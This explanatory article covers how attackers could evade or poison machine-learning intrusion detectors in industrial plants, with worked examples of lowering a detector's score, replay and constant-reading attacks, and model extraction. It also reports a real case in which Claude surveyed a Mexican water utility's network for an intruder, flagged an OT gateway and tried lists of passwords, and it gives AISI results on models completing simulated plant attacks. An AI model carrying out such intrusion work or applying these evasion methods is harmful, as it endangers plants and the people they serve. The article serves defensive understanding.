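# How attackers learn and exploit the weaknesses of machine learning in industrial plants and robots

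## What are AI defences in a plant, and how can they be attacked?

Factories, waterworks and power grids use machine learning to detect intrusions, inspect products, predict equipment failures and guide robots. This software derives its rules from example data, and anyone who can alter the data it receives may be able to make it give wrong answers. Researchers call the study of these attacks and the defences against them adversarial machine learning. Much of the research on industrial plants concerns the learned detector, a machine-learning model that raises an alarm when plant data look abnormal or like an attack.

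### One tank and its controls

A simple water system might have one tank, a pump that fills it and a sensor that measures the water level. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads the sensor and switches the pump by fixed logic, such as "start the pump below 1 metre, stop it above 4 metres". An operator follows the level on a display, and a database called a historian stores the readings. The sensors, actuators (pumps, valves and motors that act on the process), controllers and operator displays together make up an industrial control system (ICS). A real waterworks has many PLCs, which report to a central supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system.

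An ICS is one kind of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards agency, also includes building automation and transportation systems in OT. A wrong value in office IT, which handles email, accounts and files, causes inconvenience or loss, but in OT it can flood a room or wreck a pump.

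Plant owners long relied on an "air gap", meaning no network connection between the plant and the outside world. Much of that separation has gone. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) describes plants that have connected their control systems to the internet while keeping old devices with weak network security, because replacing them costs too much. *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises a report by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory, which found that over 70% of attacks on OT begin in office IT. In the 27 publicly disclosed incidents the report drew on, the preparatory phase lasted 185 days on average, giving attackers time to study the plant before interfering with its equipment.

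Taormina, Galelli and colleagues (2018), in *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms*, simulated an intruder's attack on a water tank. The attacker falsifies the level reading on its way to the PLC that controls two pumps. The PLC receives a reading of 0.5 metres, low enough to start both pumps, and they run for 60 hours. The tank fills to its limit of 6.5 metres and overflows. Meanwhile, the attacker also falsifies the level sent to the operators' system, using an offset that changes over time to hide the rise. The PLC follows its logic correctly throughout, and a simple high-water alarm on the operators' display would not help because the level shown there is false.

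### How a learned detector works

It is hard for an attacker to keep false sensor readings consistent with each other. If two pumps have run for hours, the tank level should have risen, and flows and pressures elsewhere should match. A learned detector uses these relationships to spot false readings.

*FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram et al., 2026) divides a typical detector into preprocessing, a model and post-processing. Sensor and actuator values arrive from the SCADA system at fixed intervals. Preprocessing usually puts them on a common scale, so that metres and litres per minute become comparable, and cuts the stream into short overlapping windows. Many of the detectors tested in the paper use windows of four time steps.

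The model then produces its own version of the data in one of two ways. A predicting model forecasts a value from other information. For example, one team in the competition that Taormina and colleagues ran trained neural networks to forecast tank levels from pump flow, pressure and the hour of the day. A reconstructing model, typically an autoencoder, compresses the whole window into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. A reconstructing model trained only on normal windows tends to rebuild normal windows well and strange ones badly.

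The gap between the model's value for a sensor and the value the sensor reports is the residual. To get a single score for a window, a common choice is to square the residuals and average them:

$$e = \frac{1}{Ln}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_{t,i}-\hat{x}_{t,i}\right)^2$$

Here *L* is the number of time steps in the window, *n* the number of signals, *x* the reported value and *x̂* the model's reconstruction. The score *e* is the reconstruction error. A forecasting model can use the same formula with its forecast in place of the reconstruction.

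Suppose the tank has two signals, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. At one time step, the reported level is 0.40 and the model's value is 0.70, while the reported pump flow is 0.80 and the model's value is 0.78. The residuals are −0.30 and 0.02, their squares are 0.09 and 0.0004, and the average of the squares is about 0.045. If the alarm threshold is 0.005, a score that normal data rarely exceed, the alarm sounds.

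*PhaseNet++* (2026), a detector for water-treatment data, sets that limit at the 99th percentile of the scores on a validation set, which is data held back from training. If the validation data are normal, about 1% of normal windows will exceed the limit. A detector that scored one window per second would therefore exceed it about 860 times on a day without attacks, although neighbouring windows would often do so together and an operator might see them as one alarm. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more attacks. It also gives an attacker more room, since any manipulation that scores below the limit raises no alarm.

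### Learning from attacks or from normal days

Some detectors learn from labelled data, in which somebody has marked every stretch as normal or under attack. They learn to tell the two apart, much as a spam filter does. Others, like the autoencoder above, learn only from normal operation and treat a large enough deviation as suspicious.

Labelled training gives the better reported detection rates, often above 99%. Kus and colleagues suspected that these rates reflected recognition of familiar attacks. They removed one type of attack from the training data of published detectors, then tested the detectors on that type. For some types, the detection rate fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%. This is a serious weakness because a plant has few recorded attacks to learn from, and a capable intruder has no reason to repeat them.

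The competition run by Taormina and colleagues points to the same conclusion, though it had only seven entrants. A team that trained a classifier on labelled periods found three of the seven test attacks and scored 0.534 on a scale from 0 to 1. A constant alarm would have scored 0.75, because the scoring rule favoured early detection. The team that forecast tank levels from normal operation scored 0.896 and missed one attack. The winning team scored 0.970 by running a hydraulic simulation of the network and comparing the results with the reported readings, without relying on learning normal behaviour from data. It had the network model that the organisers had used to generate the data, an advantage no real water utility can count on.

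Kus and colleagues note that detectors trained only on normal data generally catch fewer attacks and raise more false alarms. Events that aren't attacks, such as a stuck valve or a maintenance job, can also produce large residuals.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. It is close to useless when attacks are rare. For example, a detector might judge 10,000 windows, of which 100 fall during an attack.

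| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Under attack (100 windows) | 80 | 20 |
| Normal (9,900 windows) | 200 | 9,700 |

This detector classifies 9,780 windows correctly, an accuracy of 97.8%. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify all 9,900 normal windows correctly and have an accuracy of 99%.

Two other measures, recall and precision, show that the box fails. Recall is the share of attack windows that trigger an alarm. The detector catches 80 out of 100, so its recall is 80%, while the box's is zero. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified. For the detector, this is 80 out of 280, or about 29%, so an operator who follows up every alarm will find nothing wrong about seven times out of ten. Many papers combine the two measures in the F1 score, which is 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall) and comes to 0.42 for the detector.

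Precision also depends on how common attacks are, which is easy to forget when reading published results. If only one window in 10,000 falls during an attack, the same detector, with 80% recall and false alarms on 2% of normal windows, has a precision of only about 0.4%.

### Attacks on the detector itself

An intruder at the tank now has to both cause the spill and deal with the detector. Ghosh and colleagues also separate these two tasks, and they name two aims for attacking the detector. One is to hide an attack on the plant by making abnormal data pass as normal. The other is to make normal data look abnormal, so that operators get so many false alarms that they stop responding or overlook the alarm that matters. The intruder can trigger these false alarms without damaging the process, by faking enough readings to push the detector's score over the limit.

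Evasion means altering a model's inputs while the model is in use so that it gives the wrong answer. At the tank, the attacker would adjust several sensor readings together so that they agree and the residuals stay small while the water rises. The falsified readings must also be physically plausible. Ghosh and colleagues require them to stay within each sensor's valid range and change smoothly, since a thermometer reading that jumps from 10 to 50 degrees in one step would probably set off other protections.

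Poisoning means altering the data a model learns from so that it later gives the wrong answer. It matters for detectors that keep retraining on new plant data. CONCORDIA's *Anomaly detection for industrial control systems (ICS)* describes a scenario in which the attacker controls some sensors and gradually shifts their readings until the retrained detector classifies the planned attack as normal. Each shift must be small enough to avoid an alarm, and it must not make the detector misclassify untampered data, because the false alarms would reveal the attack.

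Model extraction means copying a model by studying its behaviour. The attacker needs query access, which is the ability to submit or watch a model's inputs and see its outputs. For a detector, the output may be only whether an alarm sounded. The attacker uses these inputs and outputs to build a surrogate model, an imitation of the target on which to prepare an attack undetected. Ghosh and colleagues train up to three surrogates of increasing complexity and stop early if one matches more than 95% of the target's verdicts. Extraction does not harm the plant itself, but it is useful to an attacker because of transfer, which is when an input prepared against one model also works against another.

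### The two water systems behind the research

Plant owners rarely publish their data, and almost never publish data from attacks, so researchers repeatedly use a few public datasets, especially SWaT and BATADAL.

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small but real treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). It has six stages, from raw-water intake to reverse osmosis, and produces about 19 litres a minute. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment Systems* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes 11 days of continuous operation in December 2015, seven of them normal and four with attacks. The dataset contains 946,722 samples, recorded once a second from 51 sensors and actuators. The paper reports 36 attacks, 26 of them on a single point in a single stage, but SUTD's official page for the data, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*,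 gives the total as 41.

*SRLR* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks on PLCs, describes the split of SWaT that researchers commonly use, with 495,000 samples for training and 449,919 for testing. About 12.14% of the test samples are under attack, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be nearly 88% accurate. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the detector in the count above would reach a precision of roughly 85% on SWaT, against 0.4% in a plant where one window in 10,000 is hostile. Good precision on SWaT is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a working plant would get.

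The labels can also be misleading. In one attack, Goh and colleagues switched off a pump and held a tank's reported level at 700 millimetres for 12 minutes, aiming to make the tank overflow. The readings took nearly two hours to settle. Labels based on the attack's start and end times mark most of that disturbance as normal, so a detector's correct alarms during it count as false positives.

The competition that Taormina and colleagues organised, BATADAL (Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms), used only simulated data. The model, C-Town, is based on a real medium-sized distribution network with 429 pipes, seven tanks, 11 pumps and nine PLCs. Entrants received two sets of hourly values for 43 variables. The first covered a full year without attacks, and the second included seven attacks covering 492 hours. The organisers kept back a test set with another seven attacks covering 407 hours.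 SUTD's *BATtle of Attack Detection Algorithms (BATADAL)* gives the length of the second set as about six months and notes that some labels are approximate. Ghosh and colleagues use 4,178 hourly points, which matches the length of that set, and about 10% of the points are under attack.

The two collections partly complement each other. SWaT has data from real pumps, with real sensor noise, but covers only 11 days. BATADAL covers a year of normal operation, but its water demand is fairly regular, and Taormina and colleagues warn that different attacks would probably produce different results. Both are water systems, so success on them doesn't show that a method would work on a refinery or a power grid.

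### How many plants use learned detectors

Nobody seems to know precisely how common AI defences are in plants. In a survey by Takepoint Research, reported in Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), 33.8% of respondents used AI for threat detection in OT and 31.5% for network monitoring and anomaly detection. Only 7.9% had deployed it for several security functions. Honeywell's 2026 benchmark report gave a figure of 72% for AI-enabled threat detection, according to Trend's *Honeywell*, a news summary. Honeywell and Nozomi Networks, which co-sponsored the Takepoint survey, both sell security products to plants.

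*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a survey of 330 professionals for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that 49% had some form of detection specific to ICS or OT, whether or not it used machine learning. Only 20% had full visibility at the level of site operations, and 10% had it one level down, closer to the controllers and sensors whose values a residual-based detector needs. Honeywell's 72% is hard to reconcile with these figures unless it includes tools that mainly monitor office IT, or respondents who are unusually well equipped.

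The 2026 SANS survey had nearly 700 respondents. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that a third were deploying AI or automation to cover staff shortages, and that real-time threat and anomaly detection was the most common investment, at 42%. If the 42% is a share of that third, it is about 14% of all respondents. Dedicated ICS and OT detection platforms caught 38% of the year's incidents, more than any other method, according to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (Help Net Security, 2026). These platforms may use machine learning, fixed rules or both.

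None of these figures distinguishes between models that check tank levels against pump flows, models that monitor network traffic, and assistants that sort alerts for analysts. AI-based monitoring has probably reached a substantial minority of plants, but it is unknown how many run the kind of detector that researchers attack on SWaT. Ghosh and colleagues still describe such detectors as "increasingly proposed for deployment". Protection for the models lags behind their use. In the Takepoint survey, just over a third of respondents had controls to protect AI tools from manipulation, and 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them.

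## What must an attacker know, and have real attackers attacked the machine learning?

To flood the tank unnoticed, an intruder must get into the plant's network, work out which false reading will keep the pumps running, and avoid triggering the learned detector. Getting in takes ordinary hacking skills, such as stealing passwords and moving from office IT into OT. Choosing the false reading takes process knowledge, an understanding of the physical plant. Avoiding the detector may take knowledge of machine learning, but often doesn't seem to.

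*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how attackers combine hacking with knowledge of the industrial process. They first break into office IT, then use what they collect there to prepare an attack on the OT. To burst a pipeline, for example, they need to know how much pressure the pipe withstands, which pumps serve that stretch, how those pumps receive commands and which safety features could prevent the burst. Past attackers have spent as long as seven months inside a target before they struck. Two factories that make the same product can have very different control systems, so what an attacker learns at one may be of little use at the other.

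Even capable attackers make mistakes. In 2017, intruders planted malware at a Saudi oil and gas plant, but an error in the code tripped the safety system and shut the plant down. Correct code could have let them cause physical damage. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can succeed with less knowledge. CRASHOVERRIDE, the malware behind the 2016 blackout in Kyiv, relied partly on guesses at the names of devices on the network, but it still cut the power briefly.

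### What an attacker can know about a model

Researchers usually divide knowledge of a model into four parts:

- **Training data:** the examples the model learned from. For the tank's detector, this might be a year of readings from the historian.
- **Features:** the inputs the model works with, including any preprocessing. Here they are the level and pump flow.
- **Algorithm:** the type of model and how it learns, such as an autoencoder with a certain number of layers.
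- **Parameters:** the numbers that training settled on, such as the autoencoder's weights.

A plant detector also has an alarm threshold, which an attacker would very much like to know.

In the white-box case, the attacker knows all of this. In the grey-box case, the attacker knows some of it, perhaps the features and the algorithm but not the parameters. In the black-box case, the attacker knows none of it, but may be able to query the model and use the outputs to build a surrogate model.

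White-box knowledge is valuable because it lets an attacker compute a gradient, which shows how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in each input. In the earlier tank example, the residuals were −0.30 for the level and 0.02 for the pump flow. If the expected values stay fixed, the gradient of the score *e* for each reported value is

$$\frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i}=\frac{2}{Ln}\left(x_i-\hat{x}_i\right)$$

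With one time step and two signals, this is the residual. A small increase in the reported level therefore lowers the score 15 times as much as an equal cut in the reported flow. If the attacker raises the level by 0.21, the score falls from about 0.045 to 0.004, which is below the alarm threshold of 0.005, so the alarm does not sound.

The gradient becomes useful when a detector monitors dozens of signals and its expected values shift with every input. An attacker doesn't need it for a single tank, because anyone who knows that running pumps fill tanks would also think of reporting a higher level.

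Research papers often assume a well-informed attacker. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) reviewed nine detectors for industrial and other physical systems. In one of the papers they reviewed, the attacker knows the plant's equations, its control inputs and the detection procedure. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) cites tests in which attacks with partial knowledge (grey-box) succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attacks with full knowledge (white-box).

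### How much of this is public

The algorithm is often the easiest part to guess, because most organisations build on the same software. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations on behalf of Microsoft. Sixteen built their models with public libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, ten used a cloud provider's machine-learning service, and only two started from scratch. The sample included one food-processing company but no power or water utility.

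Public datasets such as SWaT and BATADAL show what features a water-system detector is likely to use. Published code also helps, but it is often unavailable. Of the nine detectors that Erba and Tippenhauer reviewed, three had public code and a fourth had some. They rebuilt another from its paper and got comparable results on BATADAL, but could not reproduce its results on SWaT. Kus and colleagues requested the code for four recent papers and received one reply, a refusal. They then tried to rebuild the detectors and could not match the published results. An attacker working from the same papers would have the same trouble.

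A plant's data and its detector's parameters and threshold are not public, but an intruder may find the data in the historian. Cary and Cebul describe an experiment in which researchers trained models of a water-treatment testbed using only historian data, then tried random combinations of settings on those models. The researchers found 27 attacks that made the simulated tank overflow. The attacks also worked on the real testbed, which lacked the mechanical protections a plant might have. An attacker can therefore get both the detector's likely training data and much process knowledge from the historian, and Cary and Cebul's first recommendation is to protect it.

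### Process knowledge in the incidents of 2026

In May 2026, the cold rooms and freezers of an Israeli food producer began to warm. The refrigeration engineers expected a mechanical failure. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* reports that Profero, the security firm that investigated, found that an intruder had installed remote-access software disguised as a Microsoft update and then reprogrammed the refrigeration controllers. The plant had two carbon dioxide refrigeration systems. On the older one, the intruder changed only settings, protection limits and alarms, and the engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, the intruder also held open the valves that control gas pressure. The relief valves vented the carbon dioxide into the air, and the plant lost three compressors. The intruder had also changed the central controller's login, so the operators could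 not reverse the damage while it was happening.

No malware ran on the controllers. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors, and someone had to know that the valves could cause this and that it would destroy the compressors. Profero attributes the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, which it describes as a persona directed by the Iranian state. Cooling Post reports that the intruder also wiped a controller's configuration at this plant, but Help Net Security says that happened in a separate case.

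ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water-treatment and desalination plants, was far less well made. The security company Darktrace found that an error in the code that checks for a target makes the malware delete itself. The part meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure only adds a block of text to a configuration file, and the code for communicating with industrial equipment is incomplete. Only the code that spreads the malware on USB sticks works. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* also concludes that ZionSiphon cannot activate and contains no real industrial control code.

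The oldest of the three cases also shows the most expertise. Researchers at SentinelLabs uncovered fast16, a sabotage framework with core components from 2005, five years before the discovery of Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges. Fast16 spreads through Windows networks and subtly corrupts the results of engineering simulations, without touching machinery. Symantec found that one of its mechanisms acts only on simulations of the extreme compression that occurs in a nuclear weapon. Engineers would have seen wrong results and no sign of tampering. Kaspersky ICS CERT, the Russian security company's industrial team, notes in its quarterly review *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) that the developers kept adding support for other versions of the simulation software, which suggests that somebody used fast16.

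Help Net Security concludes from these cases that process knowledge is the scarce requirement for physical attacks. The refrigeration and fast16 cases support this well. ZionSiphon is weaker evidence, because its developers evidently knew that chlorine and pressure mattered, and the error that triggers its self-destruction is an ordinary programming mistake. DomainTools also raises the possibility that ZionSiphon was a psychological operation, which would not have required working malware.

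The wider attack figures fit the same explanation but don't prove it. Between September and November 2025, Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated attempts to read data from industrial devices, at 14,426 internet addresses. All the attempts to write data came from one machine. Attacks with physical consequences remain rare. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites figures from Waterfall Security Solutions showing 57 worldwide in 2025. But lack of motive could also explain much of this. In the same article, Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington says that criminal groups want money and that hurting people is bad for business, while states have to fear retaliation.

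Some attackers are now collecting the knowledge they lack. The security company Dragos reports that several groups are mapping control loops inside plants and taking configuration files and alarm data. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI and other agencies, describes a campaign that has been hitting US government facilities, water systems and energy sites since at least March. Help Net Security explains that the attackers connected to exposed PLCs using the manufacturers' own configuration software, copied project files from the devices and manipulated the data on operators' displays.

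Like the operators at the simulated tank, those operators were looking at numbers that an attacker had chosen. Evading a learned detector also requires false readings, so real intruders already do part of what the research papers assume. However, the published accounts of this campaign describe only how people were deceived and do not mention false readings fooling a machine learning model.

### Fooling a detector without machine-learning skill

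Kus and colleagues found that an attacker may be able to evade a detector just by using a kind of attack it wasn't trained on. They tested three detectors on data from a small gas-pipeline rig with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. The data contained 274,628 network packets, about 22% of which belonged to attacks. There were 35 types of attack in seven categories, and the researchers left both single types and whole categories out of the training data.

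The results were worst for false commands. When a neural network had not trained on commands that change the state of equipment, its recall on them fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell from 97.8% to 2.2% on commands that change control parameters. Precision hardly changed in any of these tests, so an operator would not have noticed the problem from the number of false alarms.

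Three of the attack types injected random pressure values. The detectors generally caught two of these without having trained on them, because their values were far outside the normal range, including one of 6.9 × 10³¹. The third mostly stayed within the normal range, and recall on it dropped sharply. To exploit this, an attacker would need to know the normal pressure range, but not how random forests work. The study tested only one small system and only detectors that learn from labelled attacks.

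Erba and Tippenhauer tested whether an attacker could also fool detectors designed to learn how a plant behaves. Their attacker can record normal readings and replace the values that reach the detector, but does not know the plant's physics or the alarm threshold. They tried three simple kinds of false data: a replay of old readings, a constant equal to the sensor's average, and random noise with the same average and spread as the real signal. The table gives each detector's recall.

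| Detector and data | No false data | Replay | Constant | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of one level sensor, SWaT | 63% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Learned rules linking many signals, BATADAL | 47% | 1% | 0.05% | 49% |
| Forecast of one pressure sensor, BATADAL | 28% | 0.5% | 0% | 31% |
| Classifier using three sensors, simulated SWaT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A constant reading is absurd in a working plant, and Erba and Tippenhauer say that a human operator would easily spot these manipulations. Constant readings still defeated the rule-based detector because many of its rules apply only when something changes, such as a valve opening, so a plant that appears frozen breaks no rules. Falsifying four of the 43 signals, from at most three of the nine PLCs, was enough to reduce recall to 1.4%.

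The classifier withstood the attacks better because it compared three sensors' readings with each other and with their values 100 time steps earlier. When the researchers removed either comparison, simple false data could defeat it. Replaying old readings from all three sensors defeated it completely, but when only two were replayed, its recall was still 77%.

Three of these detectors were poor, missing between 37% and 72% of the attack data before anyone falsified any readings. The researchers had reconstructed two of the three themselves, and a commercial product might do better. Even so, the experiment shows that attackers sometimes don't need white-box access, and that the ability to alter readings matters more.

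The paper and the refrigeration case concern different tasks, so they don't conflict, despite the paper's title. Erba and Tippenhauer study only how an attacker hides damage to a plant, not how the attacker causes it. The intruder in Israel needed to understand refrigeration to destroy the compressors. Hiding the damage from a detector like the first three in the table might have required only recorded readings and a way to replay them.

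### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Outside industrial plants, there is more evidence of what attackers do. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. They found no incident in which anyone had used gradients or adversarial examples, the specially altered inputs that are the subject of much of the research.

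The researchers then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning model detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the model was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to sort. The vast majority simply looked unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion techniques that have been known for decades.

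That sample contains pages that made the model uncertain, whereas a well-made adversarial page would make the model confidently wrong and never reach the experts. The phishing study therefore shows that simple tricks are common, but gives little evidence of how rare sophisticated ones are. In their presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

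In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their expertise in phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winner last, so a low query count may partly reflect more time spent thinking. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers should count this human effort when they measure what an attack requires.

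Later papers mostly agree with them. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier reviews overlooked how often modern models change, which can make an attack prepared against an older version fail. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot see the gradients of a deployed intrusion detector and normally cannot query it. The detector's inputs also depend on each other, which limits what an attacker can change. The paper considers simple, blind changes to network traffic the most practical attacks because they require no knowledge of the model.

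*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker who never computes a gradient can try random changes and keep the ones that work. Gradients mainly save attempts by showing where to look. Their absence from real attacks is therefore less reassuring, because a model can still be easy to fool without them.

### Attacks on deployed models

In 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber found a simple way to bypass an antivirus product from Cylance, which combined a machine-learning detector with a list of trusted files to avoid false alarms. They reverse-engineered the product and learned which text the list used to identify harmless files. When they added such text to malicious files, the product classified them as safe.

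*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* notes that this was a rediscovery of an old trick, in which spammers add innocent words to their messages to get past spam filters. The attack worked partly because anyone could buy the antivirus product and study it at home. Plant detectors are harder to obtain, and each one learns from its own plant's data. But an attacker who got hold of a commercial detector could study its algorithm, its preprocessing and any fixed exceptions.

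The same paper examines eight supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by the US research organisation MITRE. Five are demonstrations or disclosures by researchers, who bypassed Cylance, copied a translation model, evaded a spam filter, fooled a speaker-recognition system and used a printed patch on a hat to avoid face recognition. In another case, a misconfigured server exposed a face-recognition company's code and training data. In another, Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results, which Microsoft denied. The clearest crime was in China, where thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face check and obtained $77 million with false invoices.

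None of the eight cases concerns an industrial plant, and the published accounts of the 2026 plant incidents do not describe an attack on a learned model. The selection of ATLAS cases dates from 2023 and excluded cases without detailed references, so it does not rule out a later or poorly documented case.

The paper attributes this shortage to attackers having easier options. An intruder with white-box knowledge has probably already broken into the company and can do harm more directly. The paper therefore calls white-box attacks impractical and treats special protection for the model as a second line of defence that most companies do not need. This reasoning fits a loan-approval model better than a plant detector. A plant installs a detector to catch intruders who have already broken in, so an attacker who faces the detector normally has access already. The paper also predicts that if companies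 improve only their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

### Absence or poor visibility?

Attacks on plant models have probably been very rare. The refrigeration intruder destroyed three compressors and, as far as is known, did not have to deal with a learned detector. Many plants don't have one. Harrington says a lot of OT sites do little more than keep an inventory of their devices and trust an air gap that no longer exists.

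Attackers may have had few opportunities to evade AI detection tools. In the Takepoint survey, about a third of respondents used AI to detect threats in OT. If the sites hit in the 57 physical attacks of 2025 were typical of that survey, about 19 of them had such a tool, and some of those tools would have watched network traffic rather than the physical process. With so few encounters, it would be unsurprising to find no documented evasions, even if some attackers were capable of them.

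Such an attack would also be hard to notice. A successful evasion produces no alarm, and investigators would have to tell it apart from an attack that the detector missed without being fooled, which the experiments above show is common. The physical damage may look like a breakdown, as it did at first to the engineers in Israel. Fast16 was not publicly known for about two decades. In the 2020 interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues, only three of the 25 organisations that answered said they secured their machine-learning systems, and security staff mostly had no means of detecting an attack on a model. The later Takepoint survey found that most plants still had no controls against manipulation of their AI tools.

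Industrial investigations are slow even when no learned model is involved. In December 2025, attackers struck 30 renewable energy sites and a large heat and power plant in Poland. They damaged both IT and industrial equipment, which CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes as a rare combination among publicly reported attacks. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* covers a simultaneous incident at a smaller plant that supplies heat to 50,000 people. That analysis took more than three months, and the method of attack was new to the investigators.

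The lack of reported attacks on the machine learning is probably mostly due to a lack of attacks, because attackers have faced few learned detectors and have had easier ways to cause harm. But it is very little evidence of how well the detectors would resist an attack. It also gives no good estimate of how often attackers have tried, since almost nobody has been in a position to see such attempts.

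### Who gains from machine learning?

Attackers can use machine learning as well as attack it. In November 2020, Cary and Cebul predicted that this would help skilled attackers but not unskilled ones. They expected advanced groups to fail less often by modeling a target plant from stolen data and rehearsing attacks on the model. Such groups could also generate readings that hide an attack from a detector or flood operators with false alarms.

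Cary and Cebul reasoned that machine learning adds to the skills an attacker needs. The attacker still has to break in, steal the historian's data, understand the equipment's communication protocols and place the malicious code in the right part of the network, and must also train a useful model of the plant. They therefore thought that only states already able to attack industrial systems would benefit from modelling a plant in this way.

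The simple replays and constant readings in Erba and Tippenhauer's experiment are an exception, since an attacker needs no model to produce them. For attacks that damage the plant itself, the forecast was reasonable given the tools of 2020, but it assumed that attackers would have to build and train their own models. General-purpose AI models require much less of their users, and Kaspersky ICS CERT expects them eventually to make up for the expertise that most attackers now lack. An early sign came in Monterrey, Mexico, where an AI model identified a water utility's industrial gateway for an intruder who was looking for data to steal, but the attempt to get through it failed.

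## How much of the skill can AI models now supply?

The Monterrey intruder was collecting government data. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the unknown attacker broke into the water utility and 11 Mexican government organisations, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos for help with those related to the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts that AI models had written.

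The attacker used two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Claude did most of the technical work, from planning the intrusion to writing tools and fixing them when they failed. The GPT models analysed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. The main script Claude wrote was 17,000 lines long and had 49 modules built on publicly known hacking techniques. Another program, for controlling compromised machines remotely, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days.

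In January, after getting into the utility's office IT, the attacker told Claude to survey the network. Claude found a server that links the plant's control systems to the office and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Without being told anything about industrial systems, it correctly recognised the server as a gateway to OT and rated it an important target. Logging in required only a password. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the OT.

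Dragos concludes that the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of OT and that Claude supplied it. Claude identified the gateway within hours of the break-in, which usually takes people considerably longer. It used no new technique against industrial equipment, and Dragos says current models don't provide any, but they do speed up attacks and make the plant more visible to someone who has only broken into the office network. WaterISAC, the water utilities' information-sharing body, agrees in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that more attackers can now target OT, but does not yet consider their AI-enabled attacks autonomous or highly sophisticated.

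Even with the right password, the Monterrey attacker would still have had to work out which pumps or valves to change, and the incident gives no evidence that Claude could have helped with that. Help Net Security therefore goes a little too far in arguing that Claude supplied the scarce skill in attacks on plants. It bases this argument on the developers of ZionSiphon, who could not identify a suitable target for themselves.

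### Tests on simulated plants

Controlled tests give a better idea of how far a model can get. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, runs them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. On its "Cooling Tower" range, the model starts with access to the network and must chain seven steps into an attack on an industrial control system. Part of the attack goes through ordinary IT systems. Another range, "The Last Ones", tests a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI first estimated that this attack would take a human expert 14 hours, and later raised the estimate to 20.

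AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The newest were the first to reliably complete any of Cooling Tower's steps, but they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps. Two more rounds of tests followed in the spring.

| Models tested | The Last Ones (32 steps) | Cooling Tower (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Released up to February 2026 | Best run reached 22 steps | Best run reached 3 steps |
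| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

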